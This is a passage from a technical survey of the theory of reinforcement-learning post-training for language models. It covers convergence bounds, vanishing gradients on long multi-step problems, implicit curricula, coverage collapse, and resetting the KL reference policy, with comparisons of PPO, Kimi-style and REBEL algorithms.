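In *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) let the policy, the critic and the reward model all learn. The policy depends on the reward model, and the reward model's data depend on the policy because people compare responses that the policy generated. Gaur and colleagues therefore look for the reward model that best predicts preferences between responses from the policy that is optimal for that same reward model.

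The gradient of this objective depends on how a change in the reward model affects the fully trained policy, and this effect is very hard to compute. The algorithm estimates it with a second policy, trained on the reward plus a small multiple $\sigma$ of the preference objective. The difference between the two policies, divided by $\sigma$, replaces the exact derivative. Each update of the reward model requires many policy-gradient steps on both policies, and every step requires a new fit of the critic and new preference comparisons. The step lengths are preset and do not depend on the size of the gradient.

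The algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples to reduce the squared shortfall in the preference objective to $\varepsilon$. For a shortfall of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm then needs 10 reward-model updates, 100 policy steps per update, and 10,000 samples per step, or 10 million samples in total. It also needs about 100,000 preference comparisons.

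The bound has other error terms that more samples don't reduce. One of them is proportional to $D^7m^{-1/6}$ for a critic with $D$ layers of $m$ neurons. With three layers, making this factor smaller than 0.1 takes about $10^{26}$ neurons per layer.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. Gaur and colleagues assume that the size of the preference objective's gradient is always at least proportional to the shortfall from the optimum, which rules out by assumption any suboptimal point where the gradient is zero. They derive a similar inequality for the policy, but only by assuming that all eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix stay above a positive constant. Standard softmax policies violate this. If a transformer has a separate output layer, adding the same vector to every token's output weights changes no probability, so the Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues. Even the non-zero eigenvalues can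 approach zero as a policy becomes deterministic, and the objective they analyse has no KL penalty to prevent that.

The theorem also doesn't cover standard fine-tuning against a fixed reward model, and it bounds the fit to preferences, not the true reward.

### Why long problems have tiny gradients

The proofs for transformers mostly concern a different difficulty, the number of steps in a solution. Suppose again that the reward is 1 for getting all $L$ steps right and that each step starts with a 0.5 probability of being right. The tabular policy had to learn every step separately. If every step instead uses the same skill, a single score $s$ controls the probability $p=\sigma(s)$ of getting each step right. The expected reward is then $p^L$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $Lp^L(1-p)$.

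| Steps | Success rate at the start | Gradient at the start | Time to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.08 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 58 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 11,800 |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | $2\times10^{-11}$ | 2.9 billion |

Process rewards are one remedy, and adding shorter problems to the training set is another. If each prompt has 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps with equal probability, the policy reaches 50% success on the 40-step problems after about 37 time units instead of 2.9 billion. The short problems raise $p$ while the long ones contribute almost nothing, and once $p$ is high, the long ones have a useful gradient too. This depends on the shared skill, so the short problems would not help a tabular policy, which learns each problem separately, with the long ones.

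### A transformer that applies operations in order

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that something similar happens in a small transformer. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training against an automatic checker.) The prompt gives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and the model writes the state after each operation. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. There are $d$ possible states and $d$ operations, and the operations form a mathematical group in which order matters.

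The transformer has one attention layer, which weights each operation in the prompt, followed by a small feedforward network that already applies a single operation almost perfectly. Policy gradient trains only the attention matrix, starting from zero, so the model has to learn which operation belongs to which step. The theorems cover small, discrete gradient steps with exact gradients, normalised by the length of the problem.

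A reward of 1 doesn't prove that every step was right, because one mistake can cancel another. To handle this, Huang, Wen and colleagues write the success probability as a convolution of $L$ probability distributions over the group. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, and the leading term is simple. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong state. Once the attention is selective enough,

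$$\text{expected reward}\approx\frac1d+\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)\Delta^L,\qquad \text{gradient}\propto\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

Apart from the lucky guesses, which contribute $1/d$, this has the same form as the example with a single score.

Attention makes long problems harder still. At the start, the model spreads its attention evenly over the $L$ operations, so the correct one gets a weight of $1/L$. The feedforward network makes the correct next state about $d^{Ca}$ times as likely as each wrong one, where $a$ is the weight on the correct operation and $C$ is a constant of the frozen network. Since there are about $d$ wrong states, the correct one is likely to be chosen only if $a$ is above roughly $1/C$. Policy gradient provably learns problems with up to $C$ operations. Beyond $2C$ operations, the initial expected reward is about $1/d$ and the gradient is exponentially small in $L$. Supervised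 training on the intermediate states still works for considerably longer problems.

### Gaps between difficulty levels

Huang, Wen and colleagues then train on an equal mixture of lengths, each $R$ times the one before. The model learns the lengths in order even though no one schedules them, which is the implicit curriculum in the paper's title. The time this takes depends heavily on $R$.

The example with a single score doesn't predict this, because there a mixture of only 5-step and 40-step problems works about as well as the full range, taking roughly 29 time units. In the transformer, a longer prompt also dilutes attention. By the time the correct operation's weight reaches $1/C$ in a problem with $RL$ operations, it is already about $R/(R+C)$ in one with $L$ operations. If $R$ is large, the model makes almost no mistakes on the shorter problem, so that problem provides almost no gradient,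 and the longer one doesn't yet provide any.

The time between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is then proportional to $d^{\,C-1}$. For moderate $R$, it is at most proportional to $d^{\,CR/(R+C)-1}$, ignoring logarithms. With $C=5$ and $d=60$, these expressions equal about 13 million for very large $R$ and 36 for $R=3$, and both are multiplied by the same further factors. The theorems hold in the limit of large $d$, so these numbers only illustrate the contrast. After a plateau, the success rate on the new length rises quickly from 1% to 99%.

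Experiments support the main prediction. In a synthetic version with 96 states, the model learned problems with 5 operations when trained only on those, but made almost no progress when trained only on problems with 15 or 45. Training on a mixture of all three lengths worked much better. With a mixture of 5 and 35 operations, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout, so this run shows the plateau but not the later jump.

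Huang, Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Training on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers alone brought accuracy above 90% within 100 updates, but with 5-digit numbers alone, accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. When the training mixture included every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. When it included only 3-, 6- and 9-digit numbers, accuracy on 9-digit numbers stayed at zero.

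Sampling alone could explain the failures at zero, because GRPO gets no signal when all eight responses fail. The theorem shows that exact gradients would also be tiny in the model it analyzes, but the multiplication runs can't separate the two causes. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned 4-, 5- and 6-digit multiplication separately, so the length at which training fails depends on the base model.

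### Easy examples in other tasks

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) obtains a sharper contrast on another task. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, and a starting point. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that chain is the one it started on. The base model already steps forwards somewhat more often than backwards, but it also jumps between chains.

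Suppose a fixed fraction $c$ of the training prompts start within a few steps of the end. Gradient flow then makes every step go forwards with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ within time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, even on prompts harder than any in training. Getting a whole chain of $n$ steps right requires $\varepsilon$ of about $1/n$, so the time grows like $n^4$. If every training prompt starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in $n$. The polynomial-time result excludes prompts of intermediate difficulty, though learning also succeeded with them in experiments.

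From a distant starting point, the base model almost certainly jumps at random before it finishes, so it ends on the right chain about half the time, and the reward variance is close to its maximum. But changing one early step hardly affects where the model ends up, so the gradient is exponentially small, which causes the exponential plateau.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, and an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it excluded the test complexity. Easy examples helped substantially, but training without them still reached 52.9%, whereas in the theorem it fails completely.

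*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with two attention heads that searches a hidden tree in which every branching point has $k$ children. The transformer earns a reward of 1 for finding the goal, and an illegal move ends the attempt. After training on trees of depth 1, its success rate on trees of depth $l$ is at most of order $1/k^{l-1}$. Further training on depth 2 teaches it to leave an exhausted branch, and it then succeeds on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit $H$. But the bound on this second stage grows like $k^H$, roughly the number of endpoints in the deepest tree, because longer searches leave more room for error and the model must first become extremely reliable on the small trees.

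### Curricula that provide partial answers

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a curriculum designed by a developer. One task is parity, in which the model must find $k$ secret positions among $d$ bits and report whether the number of 1s there is odd. The base model picks positions uniformly, so it follows the whole correct path, including the decision to stop, with probability about $d^{-(k+1)}$. A wrong path still gives the right answer half the time, so the rare correct paths raise the overall success rate only slightly, and detecting such a small difference takes about $d^{2k+2}$ samples.

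The curriculum either starts with short solutions and lengthens them, or starts with most of the solution as a hint and shortens the hint. Each stage then involves one new choice among $d$ options, which reduces the total to about $(k+1)d^2$ samples. For 8 bits and 3 secret positions, the estimates are 17 million samples without a curriculum and 256 with one. In simulations, training needed 1.6 million samples without a curriculum and 76 with either kind.

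This comparison favours the curriculum in two ways. The lengthening version requires a checker for the result after each stage, which is close to a process reward, and the other version requires correct partial solutions. The theorem also allows only one large gradient step per stage, and only one step in total without a curriculum, so it doesn't show that ordinary training with many small steps needs $d^{2k+2}$ samples, or that every algorithm does.

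### Rare but reliable long answers

A model may rarely write long solutions even when it can do each step correctly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study a base model trained to compute the parity of all $d$ bits. A fraction $q$ of its training examples contain worked solutions, and the rest give only short answers. The model learns to write the worked solution correctly, but does so only with probability $q$. Otherwise it guesses a short answer, which is right half the time.

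Their theorem concerns STaR, a method that samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as if they were supervised data. Worked solutions always survive this filter and short ones survive half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a worked solution:

$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

When $q$ exceeds one third, the model also writes out the solution if it always chooses the most likely token. Reaching that threshold takes six rounds if $q$ starts at 1%, and 13 if it starts at 0.01%. Responses become longer because long ones are more often right, although the reward doesn't depend on length.

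A STaR round is much more powerful than a policy-gradient step, because the model fits the filtered responses almost completely before it samples again. A tabular policy gradient choosing between the two kinds of response would take about 105 time units to go from 1% to one third, and about 10,000 to get there from 0.01%. The proof also uses a series of linear predictors with fixed features, not a transformer.

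Transformers behaved similarly in experiments. With 50 bits and a quarter of the training data in worked form, accuracy under greedy decoding was still at chance after 50,000 iterations of pretraining, and reinforcement learning then quickly raised it to 100%. But on 7-digit multiplication with 10% worked solutions, the model never learned to carry out the long calculation during pretraining. Reinforcement learning then failed too, because doubling the odds of the long form only helps if the model can already complete it.

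### Frozen layers and idealised updates

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, take a different approach to proving guarantees for transformers. In their model, a better partial response reveals a further, finer part of the reward. A transformer learns to predict rewards, and the policy samples in proportion to the exponential of those predictions. As the predictions improve, the samples concentrate where the next part of the reward is visible. If all samples came from the reference policy instead, progress could slow to a logarithmic rate when the KL penalty is weak. The theorem assumes that the transformer is the best possible fit to the data and that the policy follows from it exactly, so it leaves out the difficulty of training either by gradient.

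The works on specific reasoning tasks differ in what they train:

| Work | Trained part | Fixed part | Reward | Update in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wen and colleagues | Attention matrix | Feedforward network | Correct final state | Small steps, exact gradient |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Attention matrix | Value matrix | Correct end point | Gradient flow, exact gradient |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | Attention and output matrices, then one output matrix | Embeddings, then also the other matrices | Reaching the goal | Gradient steps, exact gradient |
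| Bu and colleagues | Attention matrix | Feedforward networks | Correct result, at each stage with a curriculum | One large sampled step per stage |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Linear predictors | Features | Correct full response | Repeated supervised fits |

Training the attention changes how a transformer combines its inputs, so these proofs go beyond policies with fixed features. But the frozen parts often contain skills that the task depends on. In a real model, updates from lucky guesses could damage the ability to apply a single operation, and a theorem that assumes a frozen feedforward network doesn't cover this. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed some of their restrictions in synthetic experiments, training the attention and value matrices together from small random weights with sampled gradients. The model still learned to follow the chain when training included easy examples, and failed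 without them.

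## Loss of coverage during training, and resetting the reference policy

A base model that often gives the best response can become much less likely to give it during training, even while its expected reward rises. This can happen with exact gradients and a tabular policy, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters are to blame. Suppose a prompt has three responses:

| | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of score | Relative rate of change of probability |
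|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.018 | −0.027 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Bad | 0 | 10% | −0.82 | −0.082 | −0.127 |

The last column comes from differentiating the logarithm of the softmax. With $A(y)=r(y)-\bar r$ for the advantage,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)=\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2A(y').$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average growth rate of the scores, which is 0.045 here. A response becomes rarer if its own score grows more slowly than this average. The best response has the largest advantage, but the runner-up's score grows faster because the runner-up is more common, as in the earlier plateau example. Meanwhile, expected reward rises at about 0.011 per time unit.

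The damage is small in this example. The best response's probability falls to a minimum of about 7.6% after roughly 30 time units. By then the bad response is so rare that it no longer gives the runner-up much of an advantage, and the best response starts to recover. The loss is far worse if many bad responses share the bad response's probability and the runner-up is almost as good as the best response.

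### An exponential loss

Huang and colleagues make both changes in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and call the result coverage collapse. For a target shortfall $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64, the best response has reward 1, the runner-up has reward $1-3\varepsilon$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ bad responses each have reward 0. The base model gives the best response with probability 1/6 and the runner-up with probability 1/3, and the bad responses share the remaining half equally. The response coverage $C$ is therefore 6, low enough that best-of-$N$ sampling with 26 draws would miss the best response less than 1% of the time.

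They train this policy by REINFORCE with exact gradients, any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5, and any KL penalty to the base model, including none. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward from step $T$ onwards, then at some earlier step its $C$ exceeded $\tfrac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, and

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

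Expected reward rises at every step of the collapse, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

An approximate argument shows where the exponential comes from. Let $p$ be the probability of the best response and $b$ the total probability of the bad ones, and first assume there is no penalty.

1. Each bad response is so rare that its score hardly moves. Once the runner-up dominates, its advantage is about $b$, so its score rises at rate $b$ and the bad responses lose ground to it at that rate.
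2. The best response's score rises at a rate of only about $p(b+3\varepsilon)$. While $p$ is small, this is much less than $b$, so the best response loses ground to the runner-up almost as fast as the bad responses do.
3. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the factor by which $b$ has shrunk, so that $\ell$ grows at rate $b$. Dividing the rates in steps 1 and 2 shows that the ratio $b/p$, which starts at 3, falls by about $b+3\varepsilon$ per unit of $\ell$.
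4. The term $b$ shrinks like $e^{-\ell}$, so its total effect is limited. The term $3\varepsilon$ needs $\ell$ to reach the order of $1/\varepsilon$ before it has much effect. Until then, $p$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $b$ and becomes exponentially small.

The best response must then overtake the runner-up from this tiny probability, which takes time inversely proportional to it, as with two responses.

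### Why a penalty to the base model doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ gives the best response a bonus once it is rarer than in the base model. The bonus is about $\lambda\ell$, so $b/p$ now falls by $b+3\varepsilon+\lambda\ell$ per unit of $\ell$. The extra term ends the collapse when $\ell$ is around $1/\sqrt\lambda$, since $\lambda\ell^2$ is then of order 1.

A large $\lambda$ would therefore stop the collapse early, but it would also keep the final policy too close to the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward only if $\lambda\le3\varepsilon/\ln4$, or about $2.2\varepsilon$. With a penalty this weak, $\ell$ can still grow to order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which explains the exponent in the theorem.

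The penalty does limit the collapse. Without it, Huang and colleagues prove a much larger lower bound of $\tfrac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$ steps. At the largest allowed learning rate, the bounds are:

| Target shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Runner-up's reward | Minimum steps, any penalty | Minimum steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 680 | $4\times10^{25}$ |
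| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | $6\times10^{10}$ | about $10^{270}$ |

The theorem therefore implies nothing useful for a shortfall of 0.01 and has striking implications only for very small shortfalls. The policy also earns nearly the runner-up's reward while it is stuck, so the slow improvement in the middle row is only from 0.997 to 0.999. Few developers would notice such a small gap in the training reward. It could still matter if a learned reward model scored a correct answer only slightly above a plausible wrong one, because their true rewards would differ by much more.

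The slowdown is milder in a simulation by Huang and colleagues with a larger gap. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, and the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The remaining probability is shared by 100 responses with a reward of 0. With a fixed reference, a penalty of about 0.042 and a learning rate of 1, training first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

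### Mirror descent

The remedy is to penalise departure from a recent policy instead of the base model. Training then proceeds in stages. At the start of stage $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the reference policy, and the stage aims to maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \eta=\frac1\lambda.$$

A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. If every stage reaches its exact maximum, the method is called mirror descent, and each stage multiplies every probability by the exponential of its reward before rescaling:

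$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)},\qquad \pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)}.$$

The best response gets the largest factor, so its probability never falls. In the three-response example with $\eta=1$, the first stage raises that probability from 10% to 11.6%, and the best response overtakes the runner-up after 21 stages.

Tabular natural policy gradient follows the same path, so its shortfall after $t$ stages is also at most $\log C/(\eta t)$. With $\eta=1$ and a base model that has $C=1{,}000$, 691 stages are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01.

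The formula for $\pi_t$ also shows that 100 stages with $\lambda=1$ produce exactly the policy that maximises a single objective with the base model as reference and $\lambda=0.01$. Resets change only how hard it is to reach that policy by gradient ascent.

Huang and colleagues bound that difficulty for softmax-linear policies with exact gradients and one prompt. To get within $e$ of a stage's maximum, training needs at most

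$$\frac{\eta\,e^{\eta D}D^2(1+\eta D)}{2e}$$

steps, where the $e$ in the numerator is the usual constant 2.718 and $D$ is the largest distance between two feature vectors times the length of the reward's weight vector. For $D=1$ and an accuracy of 0.001, the bound is about 2,700 steps when $\eta=1$ and about $10^{50}$ when $\eta=100$. A hundred stages at $\eta=1$ would take 270,000 steps at that accuracy, although errors add up over the stages, so each would need to be more accurate.

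The exponential factor comes from the largest ratio of a response's probability under the stage's target to its probability under the current policy. When this ratio is large, the gradient can be tiny even at a poor policy, as in the Łojasiewicz-type inequality for tabular policies. A strong penalty keeps the ratio small by keeping the target close to the starting point.

### How often to reset

Resetting too often removes the effect of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference, so its gradient there is zero. The first step of every stage is therefore an unpenalised policy-gradient step, and resetting after every step gives the unpenalised algorithm that collapses. The penalty takes effect only as the policy moves away from the reference. In the three-response example, the best response becomes rarer at the start of a stage and reaches 11.6%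 by the end only if the stage runs long enough.

Resetting too rarely wastes steps on stages that are nearly finished. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, with $\eta\approx0.78$, training reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 520 steps when the reference was reset every 10 steps, and after 2,911 when it was reset every 100. With a fixed reference it took 7,364 steps, so resetting sped up training by a factor of at most 14, not exponentially.

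### Stages that are only roughly solved

Real training can't reach the exact maximum of each stage, and errors could accumulate until the best response disappears anyway. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if every one of $T$ stages ends close enough to its target $\pi^\star_t$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi^\star_t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

The final shortfall is then at most $\log(2C)/(\eta T)$, almost the same bound as for exact mirror descent. On most prompts, every policy during training gives a best response at least half as often as the base model.

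The proof of the second claim works with square roots of probabilities, because errors in them simply add up. An exact stage can't make the best responses rarer. If a stage ends at a KL divergence of $k$ from its target, the square root of their total probability is at most $\sqrt k$ below its value under the target. So if the best responses start with probability $p_0$ on a prompt, then after any number of stages

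$$\sqrt{p_t}\;\ge\;\sqrt{p_0}-\sum_{s<t}\sqrt{k_s},$$

where $k_s$ is the divergence at the end of stage $s$ on that prompt. A tolerance proportional to $1/T^2$ keeps the sum small over $T$ stages.

The tolerance is strict. With $C=6$ and $\eta=1$, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes 249 stages, and each must end within a KL divergence of $6\times10^{-9}$ of its target. "Most prompts" here means at least 80%, and this share approaches 100% slowly as the number of stages grows.

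The theorem applies to any sequence of policies, including transformers, because it doesn't depend on how training reaches each target. A more general version compares the final policy with any chosen policy instead of the best one. This is useful for open-ended prompts, where the base model may have almost no chance of giving the highest-scoring response but often gives a good one.

### PPO without clipping

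To bound the total resources training needs, one has to show that gradient ascent can meet the tolerance. Huang and colleagues do this for softmax-linear policies and rewards that are linear in the same features. Their simplest algorithm is a version of PPO with resets and no clipping. In each stage, it draws a batch of prompts, samples responses from $\pi_t$, and takes many gradient steps on that batch. As the policy $\pi$ changes, the algorithm corrects for the outdated samples by weighting each response by the importance ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$.

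Let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, so no reward can exceed $B$. Setting $\eta=1/B$ keeps every importance weight below $e^8$, about 3,000, and the ratio between the target and the current policy below $e^4$, about 55. Both limits hold throughout training, whatever the number of responses.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs $B/\varepsilon$ stages. The number of steps per stage is inversely proportional to the tolerance, which makes it about $CB^2/\varepsilon^2$. The total is therefore about

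$$\frac{CB^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

gradient steps, and $d$ times as many sampled responses for $d$ features. This depends on the base model's $C$ and not on whatever coverage the policy happens to have later, which is the property that REINFORCE lacks.

Best-of-$N$ sampling needs only about $C/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$. Training has the same dependence on $C$ but a worse dependence on $\varepsilon$. However, the trained policy needs only one response per prompt, and it also applies to prompts outside the training batch.

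The polynomial bound doesn't guarantee an advantage at realistic accuracies. In the construction for coverage collapse, $CB^3$ is about 17, so at $\varepsilon=0.001$ the formula gives about $2\times10^{10}$ steps, while the lower bound for REINFORCE with a penalty is only 680. The polynomial bound is the smaller of the two only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $0.00006$. Both bounds may be far from the real number of steps, so the simulation is a better guide to the size of the benefit.

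The guarantee also holds if the algorithm draws fresh responses at every step and so needs no importance weights. The old policy in PPO therefore has two separate roles. It supplies the batch, and it keeps the optimisation in a region where the objective is well behaved, but only the second role prevents coverage collapse.

### What clipping adds

PPO and GRPO clip the importance weights. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this keeps the estimated objective reliable. If the policy has made one sampled response 10,000 times more likely, that response's weight can dominate the batch and make the estimate unreliable. Clipping caps how much reward such a response can contribute, so the required batch size depends on the clipping thresholds and not on how large the weights become. Some developers treat clipping as a substitute for a KL penalty, but in this analysis the two address different problems.

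The clipping thresholds are just wide enough to leave the stage's target unclipped. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, they allow weights between $e^{-2\eta R}$ and $e^{2\eta R}$, which is 0.14 to 7.4 when $\eta=1/R$. A stronger penalty brings the target closer to the reference policy and allows narrower clipping, so the theory suggests tuning the penalty and the thresholds together.

For softmax-linear policies, the penalty already keeps the weights bounded, and clipping brings no theoretical benefit. For other policy classes, clipping allows the bound on the number of samples to carry over, with $B$ replaced by $R$ and $d$ by the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. This extension assumes that the class contains every stage's target and that some optimiser nearly maximises the clipped objective. It doesn't show that gradient ascent can do so, and clipping may make that harder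 because the objective has kinks at the thresholds. Whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse is an open question.

Huang and colleagues describe these algorithms as stylised versions of PPO and GRPO. The algorithms use raw rewards, so the guarantees don't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

A different family of algorithms reaches the same targets by regression. Taking logarithms in the formula for exact mirror descent gives

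$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi^\star_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-b_t(x),\qquad b_t(x)=\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r(x,y)}\big].$$

One can therefore train the policy by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides on sampled responses. This requires no importance weights, and because $\pi_t$ appears in the denominator, updating it acts as a reference reset. However, the exact value of $b_t(x)$ is unknown.

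The method used to train the Kimi K2 model replaces $b_t(x)$ with the average reward, which is a little too low unless all the rewards are equal. In the three-response example, the average is 0.82, while $b_t$ is 0.85 for $\eta=1$ and 0.824 for $\eta=0.1$. The substitution adds to the loss a term proportional to the square of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)$, which pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$ and stops it short of the target. Huang and colleagues control this bias with a stronger penalty, which requires more stages. In exchange, the loss is convex in the parameters, so any local minimum within a stage is also a global minimum.

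Another version estimates $b_t(x)$ from about $1/\varepsilon$ extra responses per prompt. This reduces the number of gradient steps by a factor of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and increases the number of samples by the same factor.

On-policy REBEL draws two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, so $b_t(x)$ cancels and doesn't need to be estimated. For softmax-linear policies, the loss is a convex quadratic and the target fits every sample exactly, so the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

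| Algorithm with resets | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $CB^3d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Kimi-style, average reward | $C^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $C^{5/4}B^{7/2}d/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| On-policy REBEL | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

The table omits constants and logarithms. Its entries are upper bounds for one kind of policy, so they don't establish that REBEL would beat the other two on a language model.

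### How far the guarantees reach

Huang and colleagues show that a stage's target lies inside the softmax-linear class exactly when the rewards are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. Assuming linear rewards therefore excludes the traps that shared features can create. For a pass-or-fail reward, this assumption requires some fixed weighted sum of the model's frozen features to be exactly 1 higher for every correct response than for every wrong one to the same prompt, so the features would already contain a perfect answer checker.

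The policy also treats each response as a single unit. In a real language model, small changes in every token's probability can multiply into a very large change in the probability of a long response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times more likely. A penalty strong enough to keep such ratios near 1 would allow only tiny changes to each token's probability.

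Resetting the reference policy preserves the base model's coverage but doesn't add to it, so it can't overcome the base model barrier for outcome rewards.

The argument that coverage collapses in practice is weaker than the argument for the remedy. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in more complicated settings because the construction is so simple. But the theorem covers one family of problems with a particular gap between the two best responses, and their only experiments are simulations with a tabular policy.

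### Resets in training recipes

Developers were resetting the reference policy before this theory existed. According to Huang and colleagues, the recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset it periodically, and the recipe for DeepSeekMath resets it whenever the reward model is retrained. The stated reason in ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, was that the KL penalty to a fixed reference can come to dominate the objective and slow the policy's updates. Other recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty.

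In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they made the current policy the new reference and restarted the optimiser. The model's score on a programming benchmark dropped sharply when they continued the first run unchanged, but validation scores kept improving after a reset with otherwise the same settings.

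This shows that a reset can rescue a failing run, but not why. Restarting the optimiser could be responsible, and later resets coincided with new data, changes to the reward and more responses per prompt. The run's settings also differ greatly from those in the theory. The penalty coefficient in *Scaling Up RL* was 0.0001, whereas the theorem for PPO without clipping sets $\lambda=B$, where $B$ is at least the highest reward. A penalty that weak can do little to keep each stage close to its reference. The run took four gradient steps per batch, within the range of one to four that Huang and colleagues describe as common, but their analysis requires enough steps to nearly solve each stage.

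*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that removing both the KL penalty and the resets from its training method substantially reduced performance. The comparison doesn't show what the resets contributed, because it removed the two together.

### A controlled comparison

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

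| Language model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also tested whether a weaker penalty for moving away from the fixed reference would work as well as resets, as it should if only the policy that training aims for mattered. For Pythia-1B, no penalty strength matched the resets. This fits the idea that resets help by changing the path training takes.

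Ackermann and colleagues explain the gain differently. They argue that training for a long time between resets moves the parameters to flatter parts of the objective, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate on the responses the policy gives there. In a run with Pythia-1B, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and then fell, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell with it. Their supporting theory covers continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not text.

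The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because win rates and gradient sizes don't show whether the best responses became rarer under the fixed reference. Long stages should help under either explanation. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward had levelled off, and Huang and colleagues need each stage to end near its target.

The benefit of resets was also less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate against the reference responses from 16.9% to 17.4% for one Qwen2.5 model, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% and from 52.8% to 49.2% for two others. Penalising the size of the gradient, with no KL penalty, gave the three models win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. This favours the flatness explanation, at least on this task.

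### Resets and flawed rewards

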